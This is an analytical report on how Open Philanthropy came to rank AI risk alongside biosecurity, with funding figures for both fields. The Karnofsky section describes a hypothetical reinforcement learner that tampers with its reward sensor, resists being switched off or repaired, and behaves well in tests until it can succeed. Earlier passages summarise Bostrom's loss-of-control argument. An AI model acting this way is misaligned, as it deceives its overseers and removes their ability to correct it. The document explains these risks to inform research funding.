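The staff were asking whether good projects would go unfunded, which is why $10 million raised this doubt about AI when $5 billion had not deterred them from biosecurity. They could see many gaps in biosecurity despite the government money, whereas AI safety had so few researchers that one large gift might pay for everything worth doing. By contrast, on the scale that 80,000 Hours later published, a 500-fold difference in annual spending is worth more than five points in AI's favour.

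### The Future of Life Institute grant

The staff answered the question by looking at what additional money would fund. The Future of Life Institute invited researchers to apply for about $6 million of Musk's money and received about 300 applications. Lempel reviewed the first round with help from Dario Amodei, a machine-learning researcher who advised Open Philanthropy. According to the organisation, they found that $6 million would leave a number of promising proposals unfunded.

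In about May 2015 they told the institute to expect at least $1 million. After sitting in on the review panel's meeting in June, they recommended $1,186,000, enough to fund all the proposals the panel considered strongest. The combined money paid for 37 projects, on subjects including learning human preferences from behaviour and keeping autonomous weapons under human control.

The review was better evidence about marginal value than a total for the field would have been, but it did not show a large shortage of money. The staff found significantly fewer very strong proposals than the institute's poll of reviewers had led them to expect. They also thought it fairly likely that some of the projects would have found money elsewhere. Part of the shortfall in strong proposals came from a condition on Musk's gift, which required the institute to pay out the same amount in each of three years. The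 institute could hardly spend its full budget under that rule if it funded any one- or two-year projects.

### The AI cause report

In August 2015 GiveWell published Open Philanthropy's cause report *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It was a "shallow" investigation, a brief one that helped the staff decide where to look further. They drew on reading, years of informal discussion and interviews with computer scientists.

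The report's most detailed argument concerned loss of control, and it followed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Machines might match people at most intellectual tasks this century, and might then surpass them very quickly. A system much more capable than any human could have a goal that differed from what people wanted, and might try to acquire vast resources for it, including resources that people need to live. In Bostrom's deliberately simple example, an AI that manages a factory has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and it converts the Earth into paperclips. The AI might understand that nobody wanted this, but it would cause the harm by pursuing its goal exactly as its designers had specified it.

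The staff gave several reasons for taking the argument seriously. The gain in intelligence that gave humans power over most other species may have been small in absolute terms, since humans evolved from their recent ancestors in a fairly short time. Machines might learn too fast for people to correct mistakes by trial and error. Nobody knew how to establish the safety of a capable system that would act in all kinds of circumstances, whereas engineers can test a bridge for a known range of loads.

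People might also misuse AI for surveillance, cyberattacks or military planning. Amodei suggested that nuclear deterrence could become unstable if one country expected another to gain a decisive advantage from AI. He thought this might be one of the most serious and least studied risks, but also one of the hardest to address. The staff thought such dangers could be as important as loss of control.

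The staff also listed serious doubts. Advanced AI might remain narrow, able to analyse scientific papers and propose experiments, for example, but not to plan strategically in other areas. It might give advice instead of acting. Progress might also be slow, as it was in chess, where programs took decades to get from the level of the top few tens of thousands of players to beating everyone. The staff concluded that when a danger was plausible and the stakes were extremely large, deep uncertainty was a reason to prepare.

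Open Philanthropy's staff did not know whether the open letter's signatories were endorsing research on loss of control in particular, since the letter covered many subjects. If they were, the staff considered their support a reason to take the risk seriously. If they were not, they had signed without examining the question, and the staff considered this a reason for concern too, because the people best placed to study the danger might be failing to do so.

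On this reasoning, the letter could only strengthen the case, which leaves out the possibility that some signatories had considered loss of control, dismissed it, and signed because of the other subjects. The staff did have better evidence on this point. They had looked for good arguments against preparing by approaching senior computer scientists and reading an online debate among critics of Bostrom's book, and they found the objections largely unconvincing. They thought many critics attacked the idea of machines with hostile emotions and ignored the problem of a badly specified goal.

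The case for tractability was weaker. Few researchers with machine-learning expertise worked on the problem, but many had now recommended such research in the letter, and applicants had asked the institute for nearly $100 million. This showed that people were willing to do the work. The staff and their advisers found it "intuitively plausible" that success on some of the proposed topics would reduce the risk, but this was still a matter of judgement.

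The staff acknowledged a strong objection to early work: the largest risks were probably at least a couple of decades away, and later researchers who could see them more clearly might do the important work and make early efforts redundant. They replied that some risks might arrive sooner, that a research field takes years to mature, and that early work might also help with nearer problems such as surveillance and autonomous weapons.

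### September 2015: joint priorities

GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project Update* (September 2015) describes how the staff's thinking developed. They had considered AI worth investigating because the stakes were high and it lacked philanthropic attention. After the Puerto Rico conference convinced them that AI was important, their "remaining concern" was crowdedness. Once they were convinced that the institute's programme needed more money, they made the grant and gave the cause higher priority.

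This is the best support in the documents for the common account, because a judgement about neglectedness removed the last obstacle to making AI a higher priority. But the staff were asking only whether AI safety had room for another funder, and did not compare its funding with biosecurity's. The search for a biosecurity specialist also remained a top priority alongside AI.

Open Philanthropy also changed its mind about hiring for AI. Interest in the field was growing so quickly that it thought the work might now need a full-time specialist, and it had begun working with a contractor, Daniel Dewey, who might take the post. The growth made a larger commitment more attractive, even though a growing field is by definition becoming less neglected.

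The new interest in AI took staff time away from biosecurity. In hindsight, the staff thought they had spent too long on the Future of Life Institute grant and could have used some of that time to find their biosecurity specialist.

At the same time they updated a public spreadsheet of their priorities, which rated the two causes as follows.

| | Biosecurity | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Overall risk | High | High |
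| Opportunities to reduce the risk | Relatively strong | Highly uncertain; credible ones exist but are difficult to evaluate |
| Need for a full-time specialist | Very high | Medium |
| Most damaging scenario | A synthetic pandemic, possibly designed to kill as many people as possible | An extremely powerful AI agent with misaligned values |
| Less damaging scenario | A natural pandemic | Use of extremely powerful AI to disrupt geopolitics |
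| Current step | Search for a full-time hire | Trial hire |

No other cause received an overall risk rating of "High". Nuclear weapons, geoengineering and climate change were all "Medium-high". The staff also rated each cause for two levels of catastrophe that Beckstead had distinguished in his August 2015 post. Only biosecurity and AI received a "High" for the more severe level.

The spreadsheet had no separate column for crowdedness. The staff considered existing funding when they rated opportunities, because they were looking for useful work that nobody was already paying for. They noted that biosecurity had many gaps "despite substantial government funding", which a philanthropist could fill directly or persuade governments to fill. They rated the two dangers equally, so the clearest difference between the causes was that they rated biosecurity's opportunities higher. On these ratings,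 a donor choosing between the two in September 2015 would have had more reason to choose biosecurity.

### The plan for 2016

AI became a higher priority the following spring. In late April, Karnofsky wrote in *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016* that AI stood out "unusually strongly" on importance, neglectedness and tractability. Dewey would work on it full time, and Karnofsky and Beckstead would each spend significant time on it.

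Karnofsky did, however, hope to recommend at least $10 million in biosecurity grants over the next year, and a biosecurity specialist had just accepted a job offer from Open Philanthropy. He set no target for AI, where he thought large grants were possible but not necessary. He expected the extra work on AI to displace some of the work on choosing new causes and improving the organisation's methods, but he did not propose cutting biosecurity. The extra AI work was also one reason he set no goal for funding scientific research.

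A week later, Karnofsky explained the choice in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity*. He called AI the organisation's largest "bet" on any focus area that year. The organisation was betting senior staff time, which was scarcer than money. He was not sure he would find large grants to make in 2016 and wanted to lay the groundwork for later years.

### Karnofsky's case for AI

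The case began with the estimate that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. In a companion post, Karnofsky called this figure moderately robust, and he was highly confident that a thorough investigation would support a chance of at least 1%.

A survey of leading AI researchers also supported this view. The median date they gave for a 10% chance of machines that could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person was 2024, and the mean was 2034. Karnofsky put little weight on the survey because he thought the researchers had answered without much thought. He relied more on long discussions with three researchers who were close friends, Amodei, Steinhardt and Chris Olah. They had tried to list the main unsolved problems in AI. The list did not seem especially long, and several problems might share a solution. Together, their estimates implied a probability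 of 10% or more.

For comparison, Karnofsky gave at most a 5% chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years. He wanted to show that 10% was a considered estimate, not just a refusal to rule something out. He admitted that the three researchers were fairly junior and unrepresentative, and that he could not expect to convince readers with undocumented conversations. Outsiders therefore had little way to check the estimate.

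Karnofsky's next premise was that AI was "something of an outlier" in importance. Transformative AI could give enormous power to whoever misused it, and an accident with it could be a global catastrophe. He thought catastrophic accidents were probably not very likely, since people would take precautions, but the stakes were so high that even a modest probability mattered. In his view, the stakes were far enough above those of any American policy issue the staff had studied to make up for the 90% chance that the technology would not arrive within 20 years.

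He did not compare AI with biosecurity in the same way, but in the companion post he considered other developments that might transform the world, such as very cheap clean energy. He doubted that most of them were much more likely than transformative AI in the next 20 years, and named pandemics as the major exception. Since a pandemic might well be more likely, AI's advantage over biosecurity in importance had to come mainly from how much AI might change the world.

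In assessing neglectedness, Karnofsky distinguished research that made AI more capable from research on its risks. Universities and companies spent heavily on the first, but the field gave its researchers little incentive to do the second. Only a few organisations specialised in the risks. Most had ties to effective altruism and little contact with mainstream machine learning, and he believed some could use much more money. Musk was now concentrating on OpenAI, a non-profit research company at the time, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder on a similar scale. He saw a particular need for institutions that could work out how governments and companies should respond to transformative AI.

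He called the case for neglectedness "fairly strong" but thought that it, too, left plenty of room for doubt, because prominent people had taken up the cause and several well-funded AI laboratories wanted to reduce the risks. They might pursue nearly every useful approach and leave Open Philanthropy with nothing to add. In the terms 80,000 Hours later used, he worried that the companies' indirect effort would make direct effort by safety organisations unnecessary.

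Tractability had long been his biggest reservation. He had given significant weight to the argument that transformative AI might be more than a century away and use methods so different from current ones that present research would be irrelevant. He changed his mind for two reasons. If the technology might arrive within 20 years, research on existing methods was more likely to apply to it. Conversations with researchers had also persuaded him that substantial technical work was worth doing whenever the technology arrived.

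One of his examples concerned reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximize a numerical reward. A system that plays a video game can raise its reward only by playing better, but a more capable system in the wider world could tamper with the sensor that reports the reward, set it permanently to the maximum, and try to stop anyone from switching it off or repairing it. The system might behave well in tests and do this only once it had learned enough about the world to succeed. Researchers could already look for ways to give a system a goal in the world itself, so that a false sensor reading would not count as achieving it.

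Karnofsky also thought that early grants could bring more technically skilled people into the field, which might be valuable even if their first projects failed. He claimed only "reasonable tractability" for AI, but thought that was enough to prioritise it given its "extremely high importance" and "high neglectedness".

Open Philanthropy had a practical advantage in AI risk because it knew many of the people who had thought about the subject longest and had contacts among leading machine-learning researchers. But there were few grants it could make quickly in the area. Karnofsky normally preferred causes with many such grants, because the organisation had more money than staff to spend it.

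He had also been testing his views on outsiders. Over about two months, the staff requested conversations with 35 AI researchers they did not already know well, especially sceptics, and held 25. They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected, and most of the researchers seemed broadly supportive. This was only mild evidence in favour of the plan, because most of the researchers had spent little time on the question and a few prominent people who might have been highly sceptical declined to talk.

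### How Karnofsky changed his mind

In September 2016 Karnofsky described the longer history of his views in a personal document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He had first heard about AI risk in 2007, from supporters of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He already accepted that very powerful AI could transform society and might not share human values. But hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed the institute's arguments, and he concluded that experts probably had strong objections they had not bothered to publish.

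By 2012 Karnofsky thought the main objection was that the institute assumed advanced AI would be an "agent", which acts in pursuit of a goal. He expected it to be more like a "tool" that people would use for their own purposes, and friends in technical fields often found this idea intuitive when he explained it.

His confidence began to weaken after he moved to San Francisco in 2013 and met more people who worked on AI. Their colleagues seemed uninterested in the risks, or afraid of looking unserious, and seemed to have no concrete reasons for dismissing them. He was more surprised when *Superintelligence* attracted much favourable attention, because he had skimmed the book before publication and would have expected AI researchers to ignore or attack it. Stuart Russell, a co-author of a leading AI textbook, agreed that aligning a machine's goals with human values was a real problem. Karnofsky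 saw no AI researcher raise the objection about tools. Reports from Puerto Rico then convinced him that the strong hidden counterarguments he had imagined did not exist.

He decided that no academic field was responsible for the subject. The risks raised both technical and social questions and did not belong to any particular branch of computer science, so AI experts had no special reason to have studied them. He had once counted this lack of attention against the cause, but it now looked to him like an oversight.

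80,000 Hours draws the same distinction between good and bad reasons for neglect. Karnofsky had known for years that few people worked on AI risk, and for most of that time he took that as a warning. He counted it in the cause's favour only when he had a different explanation for it.

By early 2015 Karnofsky was worried that he had become interested in the cause too late, because the attention that followed the book, the open letter and Musk's gift might have meant that the area "was no longer neglected". During the rest of the year he helped to investigate the Future of Life Institute's programme, and Dewey surveyed the whole field. Karnofsky also came to expect transformative AI sooner than before. All of this made the cause more appealing.

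A broader change in outlook made Karnofsky more receptive. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) recalled that he used to distrust projects whose organisers could not try something, observe the result and adjust, which is hard to do when working on a technology that does not yet exist. Reading about the history of science and philanthropy had persuaded him that careful reasoning sometimes succeeded without such feedback. He had also come to trust effective altruists more, partly because several causes they favoured, including biosecurity, had done well when his staff investigated them.

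### Which criterion moved

The neglectedness of AI risk had been fairly constant. In June 2014, Berger and Karnofsky both thought AI risk received little philanthropic attention. Musk's pledge made this uncertain for part of 2015, but the grant review largely restored the earlier view. By May 2016 the field had more money and more prominent supporters than two years before, so its neglectedness had, if anything, declined slightly, and an increase in neglectedness cannot explain why AI rose in priority. However, AI might have kept its earlier rank if the staff had found in 2015 that Musk's money covered every good proposal.

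In May 2016, Karnofsky wrote that he had long regarded AI as important and neglected, which suggests that his view of its tractability had changed most. Yet in September he listed the importance of AI risk among the subjects on which he had changed his mind "fairly dramatically". The two statements are easier to reconcile if importance covers both the size of the stakes and whether the danger is real. He had accepted for years that the stakes would be enormous if the danger was real, but until about 2014 he had assumed that experts had good reasons to doubt it.

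His new view of timing strengthened the case for AI on both criteria. An earlier arrival made the problem more urgent and made present research more likely to be relevant.

Biosecurity lost first place because Karnofsky's assessment of AI rose, not because its own standing fell on any of the three criteria. He still described biosecurity as outstanding in September 2016, and the staff never cited government spending as a reason to give it a lower priority.

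The apparent change was partly due to a change of author. Berger wrote the 2014 ranking, and Karnofsky, who already disagreed with him about AI, wrote the 2016 case for working on it. Karnofsky said that the organisation deliberately gave key individuals, including himself, major weight in choosing causes, and that his own shift from sceptic to advocate was a major factor in its decision to work on AI. A different leader applying the same three criteria might have kept Berger's order.

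### Published reasons and actual motives

The documents record the reasons staff were able and willing to publish, but they do not show how much each reason influenced the decision. Karnofsky was unusually open about influences that had nothing to do with the criteria. He shared a house with Beckstead, who had closer connections to effective altruists than he did, and he thought his changing social circle had been a factor, "though a relatively minor one". He also worried that his advisers and the wider movement formed an echo chamber that exaggerated AI's importance. The published record does not show whether he judged the size of these influences correctly.

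According to the academic article *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, effective altruists relied mainly on "entrepreneurial intuition" to judge how urgent and important AI safety was. This fits the 20-year forecast fairly well, because Karnofsky put little weight on surveys and relied on the judgement of people he trusted. It fits the staff's view of crowdedness less well, because they read the grant applications before deciding that the field needed more money.

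Karnofsky said he would have ranked AI lower without his 20-year forecast, but neither he nor Berger said what they would have done if governments had already been spending billions of dollars a year on AI safety.

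## What was already being spent on biosecurity

The American government spent about $5.56 billion on civilian biodefence in the 2012 fiscal year, but only $478 million of that went to programmes devoted solely to biodefence. Both figures appear in Open Philanthropy's *Biosecurity*, a brief cause report based mainly on conversations with four specialists in 2013. On the scale that 80,000 Hours later published, using the smaller figure makes biosecurity look two points more neglected.

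### What the $5.56 billion bought

In *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014*, Sell and Watson (2013) calculated the figures by adding up funding for programmes at nine federal agencies. They included a programme if biodefence was its only goal or a significant one. They left out work useful only to soldiers, general disaster programmes that did not mention biodefence, and money reserved for pandemic influenza. Berger was especially worried about influenza, so the total omits some of the spending most relevant to his concerns.

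The 2012 total breaks down as follows, in millions of dollars.

| | All spending | Programmes only for biodefence |
|---|---|---|
| Research on biodefence and emerging infections (National Institutes of Health) | 1,307.8 | 0 |
| Preparedness of state and local health departments | 657.4 | 0 |
| National stockpile of drugs and vaccines | 533.8 | 0 |
| Later-stage development of drugs and vaccines | 415.0 | 0 |
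| Hospital preparedness | 375.0 | 0 |
| Other health programmes, including food protection | 634.7 | 0 |
| Department of Defense | 922.6 | 260.3 |
| Department of Homeland Security | 335.2 | 218.0 |
| Six other agencies | 378.1 | 0 |
| Total | 5,559.6 | 478.3 |

Most of the health money served several purposes. Hospital grants, for example, paid for extra capacity for use in any emergency, and the research budget covered the basic biology of infectious disease as well as defences against particular weapons.

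To count as "only for biodefence", a programme had to deal entirely with deliberate attacks on civilians. Almost half of the $478 million went to a Pentagon programme that helps other countries control dangerous pathogens and supports their laboratories. Another $112 million went to BioWatch, a system for detecting biological agents early. Under this definition, a programme against a small anthrax attack qualifies but one against a natural pandemic does not, however many people the pandemic might kill. The $478 million therefore measures spending on bioterrorism and is a poor guide to spending on catastrophic risk.

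Spending on programmes only for biodefence was also unusually low in 2012. Congress paid for Project BioShield, a fund for buying drugs and vaccines against possible weapons, in a few large instalments, none of which fell in that year. Over the thirteen years to 2013, biodefence-only spending averaged about $1 billion a year and made up 18% of the total, compared with 9% in 2012.

### Why foundations left

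Private funders spent far less than the government. The Sloan Foundation spent about $44 million on biosecurity between 2000 and 2010 and then ended its programme. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations had also left the field. Open Philanthropy knew of only one remaining funder with a programme dedicated to biosecurity, the Skoll Global Threats Fund, which appeared to have spent about $1.5 million in 2011. The federal government spent roughly 3,800 times as much on biosecurity that year. A few other foundations funded related work, including the Rockefeller Foundation, which ran a $21 million programme on disease surveillance networks from 2008 to 2011.

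Tom Inglesby, who ran a biosecurity research centre at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, explained the retreat to Berger in GiveWell's *Conversation with Tom Inglesby on October 2, 2013* (2013). Interest had surged after someone posted anthrax spores to politicians and journalists in 2001, but no prominent attack had followed, and foundations and governments tend to concentrate on immediate problems. Some people also avoided the subject because it was frightening. In the 1990s the difficulty had been different, because security funders thought of biosecurity as public health and public health funders thought of it as security.

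These are bad reasons for neglect in the sense 80,000 Hours uses, because none of them implies that the work would achieve little. A foundation would have a better reason to leave if the government had taken over the work the foundation had funded, but Inglesby did not think this had happened. Agencies paid outside groups for work the agencies wanted, but researchers were losing the ability to do independent work that might change what the agencies did.

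Inglesby had an interest in the answer, since his centre, with 28 staff and about $6 million a year, relied partly on foundation grants. He also said that the budgets of federal agencies working on biosecurity had roughly halved in five years. But the totals compiled by Sell and Watson, who worked at the same centre, rose from $5.46 billion in 2008 to an estimated $5.86 billion in 2013. Inglesby's concern about hospitals was better supported. Their preparedness grants fell from $474 million in 2006 to $375 million in 2012, and he warned that with further cuts they would lose the specialists who plan for disasters.

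### Steering the public budget

Open Philanthropy suspected that advocacy would bring a new donor the highest returns because government spending was so large. A donor giving $5 million a year would add less than 0.1% to a $5.56 billion annual budget, but persuading officials to spend 1% of that budget better would affect about $56 million a year.

Inglesby's centre had just finished a project of this kind, on what held back new diagnostic tests for infectious diseases. Its staff found that the government often paid for the early science but not for expanding production. After four months' work, they brought together officials from the White House, the health department and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, along with several large foundations, to discuss how to invest differently. A study and a meeting cost very little compared with the research budgets they might redirect.

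The value of advocacy depends on its chance of success and on how the money would otherwise be spent. Suppose, with invented figures, that a $5 million campaign has a 10% chance of moving 1% of the budget from useless projects to valuable ones for five years. It would redirect an expected $28 million or so, more than five times its cost. If the old projects were half as valuable as the new ones, the expected gain would be worth about $14 million. With a 1% chance of success, the expected gain would be less than the campaign's cost even if the old projects were useless.

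Under logarithmic returns, an added dollar is worth a tenth as much when the budget is ten times as large. But a donor who improves the use of 1% of the larger budget also affects ten times as many dollars, so the two effects cancel. The $5.56 billion in government spending is therefore a strong objection to paying for more of what the government already buys, but not to influencing what it buys, unless large budgets are harder to influence than small ones. This spending can even be a reason to enter the field, because an advocate in a field without public money must first persuade a government to provide some.

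Large budgets may well be harder to influence, and American biodefence has the added problem of never having had a single budget. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Budget Reform for Biodefense* (2018) called for one integrated request covering at least five years, with the vice president helping to set the main priorities. Without such a request, an advocate has to follow many programmes in many agencies. Inglesby also said that few legislators were still closely involved in biosecurity, so an advocate would face little competition for their attention but would find few allies.

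Open Philanthropy's staff had some evidence of room for improvement. In 2011 the Bipartisan WMD Terrorism Research Center gave the United States an F on five of seven measures of readiness for a global biological crisis. But the staff admitted that they did not adequately understand what anyone should do about such gaps, and they had not yet identified a particular policy that a grant could change. At this stage, the possibility of influencing public spending was a plausible reason to investigate biosecurity further.

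### The Biological Weapons Convention

In the common account, the Biological Weapons Convention is also a sign that biosecurity was already being addressed. The treaty, in force since 1975, forbids its members to make or keep biological agents and toxins of types or in amounts that have no peaceful justification. It also forbids weapons designed to deliver them. Members may still study dangerous pathogens to develop vaccines and other defences.

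In 2020, Gregory Lewis, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, wrote in 80,000 Hours' *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks* that 183 of the 197 states that could join the treaty had ratified it. He added that nobody has the power to check whether they comply or to punish them if they do not.

Verification is difficult partly because, as Inglesby noted, the vaccine and agriculture industries routinely use techniques like those governments once used to make biological weapons, so an inspector who found suitable equipment would have proved very little. The political obstacles are as serious. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection agreement, ending years of negotiation, and any member can block another attempt because decisions must be unanimous. Members do promise to send each other information about their laboratories and defensive research, but according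 to Lewis, fewer than half had sent any in the previous three years, and 57 had never done so.

Signing the Biological Weapons Convention did not stop the Soviet Union from running a secret weapons programme that at its height cost billions of dollars and employed tens of thousands of people. Its scientists allegedly produced plague, smallpox and anthrax on an industrial scale and engineered pathogens to resist treatment and evade vaccines. Russia admitted in 1992 that offensive work had continued under the treaty, but it now denies this.

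According to Lewis, the treaty had a permanent staff of about three full-time employees and a smaller budget than a typical McDonald's restaurant. The members' 2017 meeting took place only because some governments had paid more than they owed, and the 2018 meeting ended a day early for lack of money. In 2022 the members agreed to add a fourth post.

A treaty can reduce a danger without much spending if governments obey it, so a small office does not prove that the convention achieves little. Any such benefit counts under importance, because it makes the remaining problem smaller, but it does not show that many people are working on what remains. The convention also deals with what governments do, and has little bearing on natural pandemics or accidents in legitimate laboratories.

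The convention looks more like a neglected opportunity than a sign of crowding, since one extra employee would have increased its staff by a third. Lewis thought the shortage of money was perhaps the easiest of its problems to fix. A larger office could organise meetings and chase missing declarations, but it could not inspect a laboratory unless members agreed unanimously, which they have failed to do.

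Governments showed a similar lack of interest in prevention. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's analysis of the proposed 2008 budget found that efforts to stop states and terrorists from developing, acquiring or using biological weapons had received less than 2% of federal bioweapons-related funding since 2001. The rest went mainly to preparing for possible attacks.

### How much addressed the worst events

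Lewis suggested that a biological event begins to threaten civilisation when it kills around 10% of humanity, or about 780 million people in 2020. In one worst-case model, antibiotic resistance kills 100 million people over 35 years, and Lewis still did not consider it a plausible threat to humanity's long-term future.

Much of American biodefence was aimed at events far smaller than pandemics. By 2012 the government had committed about $1.2 billion from Project BioShield to anthrax vaccines and treatments and almost $500 million to botulinum antitoxin, compared with just under $1 billion for smallpox. Neither anthrax nor botulism spreads from person to person as smallpox does, so well over half of this money went to threats that could hardly cause pandemics. Inglesby said that most disaster response arrangements suited relatively small events. Hospitals had coped well with the Boston Marathon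 bombing in 2013 but would struggle with a large attack or pandemic. The main exception was influenza, because the government had spent eight years developing vaccines and antiviral drugs for it.

The rest of the money also did something about catastrophic risk. A surveillance system that detects small outbreaks may also detect the start of a very large one, and efforts to keep pathogens away from terrorists can prevent attacks of any size. In an interview that Lewis quotes, Inglesby argued that the response to a catastrophe would depend on the same hospitals, public health agencies and drug companies as the response to an ordinary epidemic. He wanted people who worried about the worst events to join the existing field, and thought they would lack credibility with other scientists if they formed a separate one.

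Lewis tried to allow for this overlap. He pictured each biosecurity programme as an arrow, with its length representing funding and its direction representing how closely the programme's aims match the reduction of catastrophic risk. Only the part of each arrow that points towards that goal should count, so a $1 billion programme at an angle of 60 degrees to it would count as $500 million. He estimated that world spending of several billion dollars a year was equivalent to about $1 billion of well-targeted work. Most of that $1 billion came from programmes that were not explicitly about catastrophic risks but were unusually useful against them, according to a note in 80,000 Hours' updated guide, *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*.

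The result is "guesstimated", in Lewis's word, and depends heavily on the weights. He put American spending alone at about $3 billion in 2019. That counts as $1 billion if each dollar is worth a third as much as a well-targeted dollar, or $300 million if it is worth a tenth as much. Using $300 million instead of $1 billion adds a point to biosecurity's neglectedness score. Nobody has measured these weights, and reasonable people could disagree by more than the difference between a third and a tenth.

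Lewis's $1 billion figure already includes ordinary public health's contribution, so a scorer who uses it should not also lower the tractability score to account for that contribution.

Some direct evidence suggests that additional money could still do a lot of good. The World Bank estimated that spending $1.9 to $3.4 billion a year on human and animal health would make pandemics 20% less likely and return 14 to 49% on the investment. Lewis considered this optimistic and calculated that with a 10% reduction, the benefits would only equal the costs. The estimate covers pandemics in general, so it supports spending more on biosecurity but doesn't show that the extra money would do much about an engineered pathogen.

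Crowding also varied within biosecurity, which a total for the whole field would have hidden. For Open Philanthropy's *Research and Development to Decrease Biosecurity Risks from Viral Pathogens* (2018), two staff biochemists each spent about seven weeks surveying possible defences. They found diagnostic tests highly crowded and vaccine research generally crowded, while drugs that work against many kinds of virus received little attention. Companies can sell tests for everyday infections whether or not a catastrophe occurs, whereas a product that matters mainly in a rare disaster offers a smaller and less reliable income. The biochemists reasoned that even within diagnostics, tests designed for entirely new pathogens might be neglected.

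Founders Pledge's 2023 guide for donors, *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, argues that the very worst pandemics would do disproportionately more damage than lesser ones, yet receive disproportionately little attention. One former senior American policymaker said that without philanthropists, work in the area was "not going to get funded". The guide draws on interviews with specialists who want more money for their field, but their complaint is consistent with how earlier budgets were spent.

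### Spending after COVID-19

American biodefence spending grew from an estimated $17 billion in 2019 to $27 billion in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours. Lewis's figure for 2019 was only about $3 billion because he counted just the biosecurity and pandemic preparedness parts of a $14 billion health security budget, at $1.6 billion each. He acknowledged that some of the money for general emergencies was probably relevant too. Comparing his figure with the $27 billion for 2026 would suggest a ninefold increase, but spending measured consistently rose by about 60%.

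A rough 2024 estimate put world spending on preventing and limiting disease outbreaks at about $130 billion a year. Very little of this was specifically for the most catastrophic pandemics. The figure is hard to use when comparing causes, because most of the value of this spending comes from ordinary work on infectious disease.

Official figures for individual agencies are more precise but cover only part of the effort. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the federal agency that prepares for public health emergencies, has a budget of about $3.69 billion for 2026, according to its *Operating Plan for FY 2026* (2026). ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request Highlights* proposes $3.3 billion, a cut of $355 million. Some of that money would help American factories make antibiotics and intravenous fluids, which would be useful in ordinary shortages as well as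 in a pandemic.

The government's estimate of what it needs is much higher. ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) puts the cost of developing and stockpiling drugs, vaccines and other medical defences at $66.9 billion for 2025 to 2029. Funding at the levels proposed for 2026 would leave a gap of $33.5 billion, or half the total. Agencies have an incentive to overestimate their needs, and the gap does not show that a small private grant would achieve much. But persuading Congress to close even a few percent of it would raise more than most foundations could give.

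The pandemic did not produce lasting political interest in preparing for the next one. In 2023 Jason Matheny, who had led White House policy on technology and national security, told Founders Pledge that policymakers were "sick and tired" of hearing about the pandemic and paying for it. Philanthropic funding had also shrunk, partly because the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had eliminated its founders' charitable funds.

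Federal bodies involved in biodefence received more than $20 billion in 2024, but the new administration began to cut or close many of their programmes early in 2025 (Leader's Edge, 2025). Research may be especially vulnerable. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases spends about a third of its $6.6 billion budget on biodefence and emerging infections. Infection Control Today (2026) cites a report in *Nature* that officials had told staff to remove the word "biodefense" from the website of the institute's parent agency.

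Some new spending is more relevant to the events that concern longtermists. The 2026 federal budget funds work on a system to detect biological threats, which could find an unfamiliar pathogen before many people fall ill by reading the genetic material in samples. But 80,000 Hours reports that many countries still have inadequate stocks of protective equipment, which can work against a pathogen that defeats every existing drug and vaccine. Researchers at Blueprint Biosecurity, a non-profit, estimate that reusable respirators for essential workers throughout the world would cost about $50 billion over 20 years. That is $2.5 billion a year, less than a tenth of what the United States alone now spends on biodefence.

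## What was being spent on AI safety, then and now

In 2014, two organisations did nearly all AI safety work and together spent $1.75 million, according to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). The *AI safety funder bulletin*'s forecasts of giving by 13 philanthropic funders in 2026 add up to about $1.85 billion, roughly a thousand times the 2014 figure.

### The field of 2014 and 2015

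The two organisations were the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Future of Humanity Institute. Open Philanthropy's AI cause report put MIRI's 2014 income at $1,237,557. MIRI had raised slightly more in 2013, but only because one donor made an exceptional gift of about $525,000.

The Future of Humanity Institute had a budget of about £700,000 ($1 million) in 2013. It studied threats to humanity in general, so only part of that money went to AI. AI Impacts estimated that share from the institute's projects, which helps explain why its total for 2014 is lower than the two budgets combined. Three other organisations were too new to have budget figures: the Future of Life Institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, and a Stanford project called the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence.

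Musk's $10 million was nearly six times what the field had spent in 2014, but the money took years to reach researchers. Because universities take months to process a grant, AI Impacts assumed that the scientists who won grants spent nothing in 2015, 37% of the money in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. The field spent only $3.3 million in 2015, so a funder who judged it by announcements would have overestimated how crowded it was. Most of the increase from 2014 came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the first company researchers to work on AI safety.

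The roughly 300 applicants for Musk's money asked for nearly $100 million, more than 50 times what the field spent in 2014. That total overstates how much the field could use. The proposals that the review panel considered strongest cost about $7.2 million.

*Room For More Funding In AI Safety Is Highly Uncertain* (2016) estimated that existing organisations and projects could have used $10 million to $25 million productively in 2016, and described this estimate as conservative. The field spent $6.6 million that year, leaving a gap of about $3 million to $18 million. That was large for the field but small for a foundation with billions to give away.

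### Where safety work ends and ordinary AI research begins

The early totals cover only projects that described themselves as AI safety or were described that way by people in the field. AI Impacts left out mainstream computer science on related questions, such as how to prove that a program meets its specification, because it could not easily judge which of this work was relevant or find out what it cost.

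The excluded work belonged to a much larger field. In 2015 the US National Science Foundation spent $195 million on research into information and intelligent systems, according to AI Impacts' *Funding of AI Research*. This one agency spent about 60 times as much as the whole AI safety field. Technology companies also spent heavily.

If a tenth of the agency's money helped to prevent AI catastrophes as much, dollar for dollar, as deliberate safety work did, the total effort in 2015 would be about $23 million instead of $3.3 million, and AI safety would look seven times less neglected. If only a thousandth of it helped, the total would barely change.

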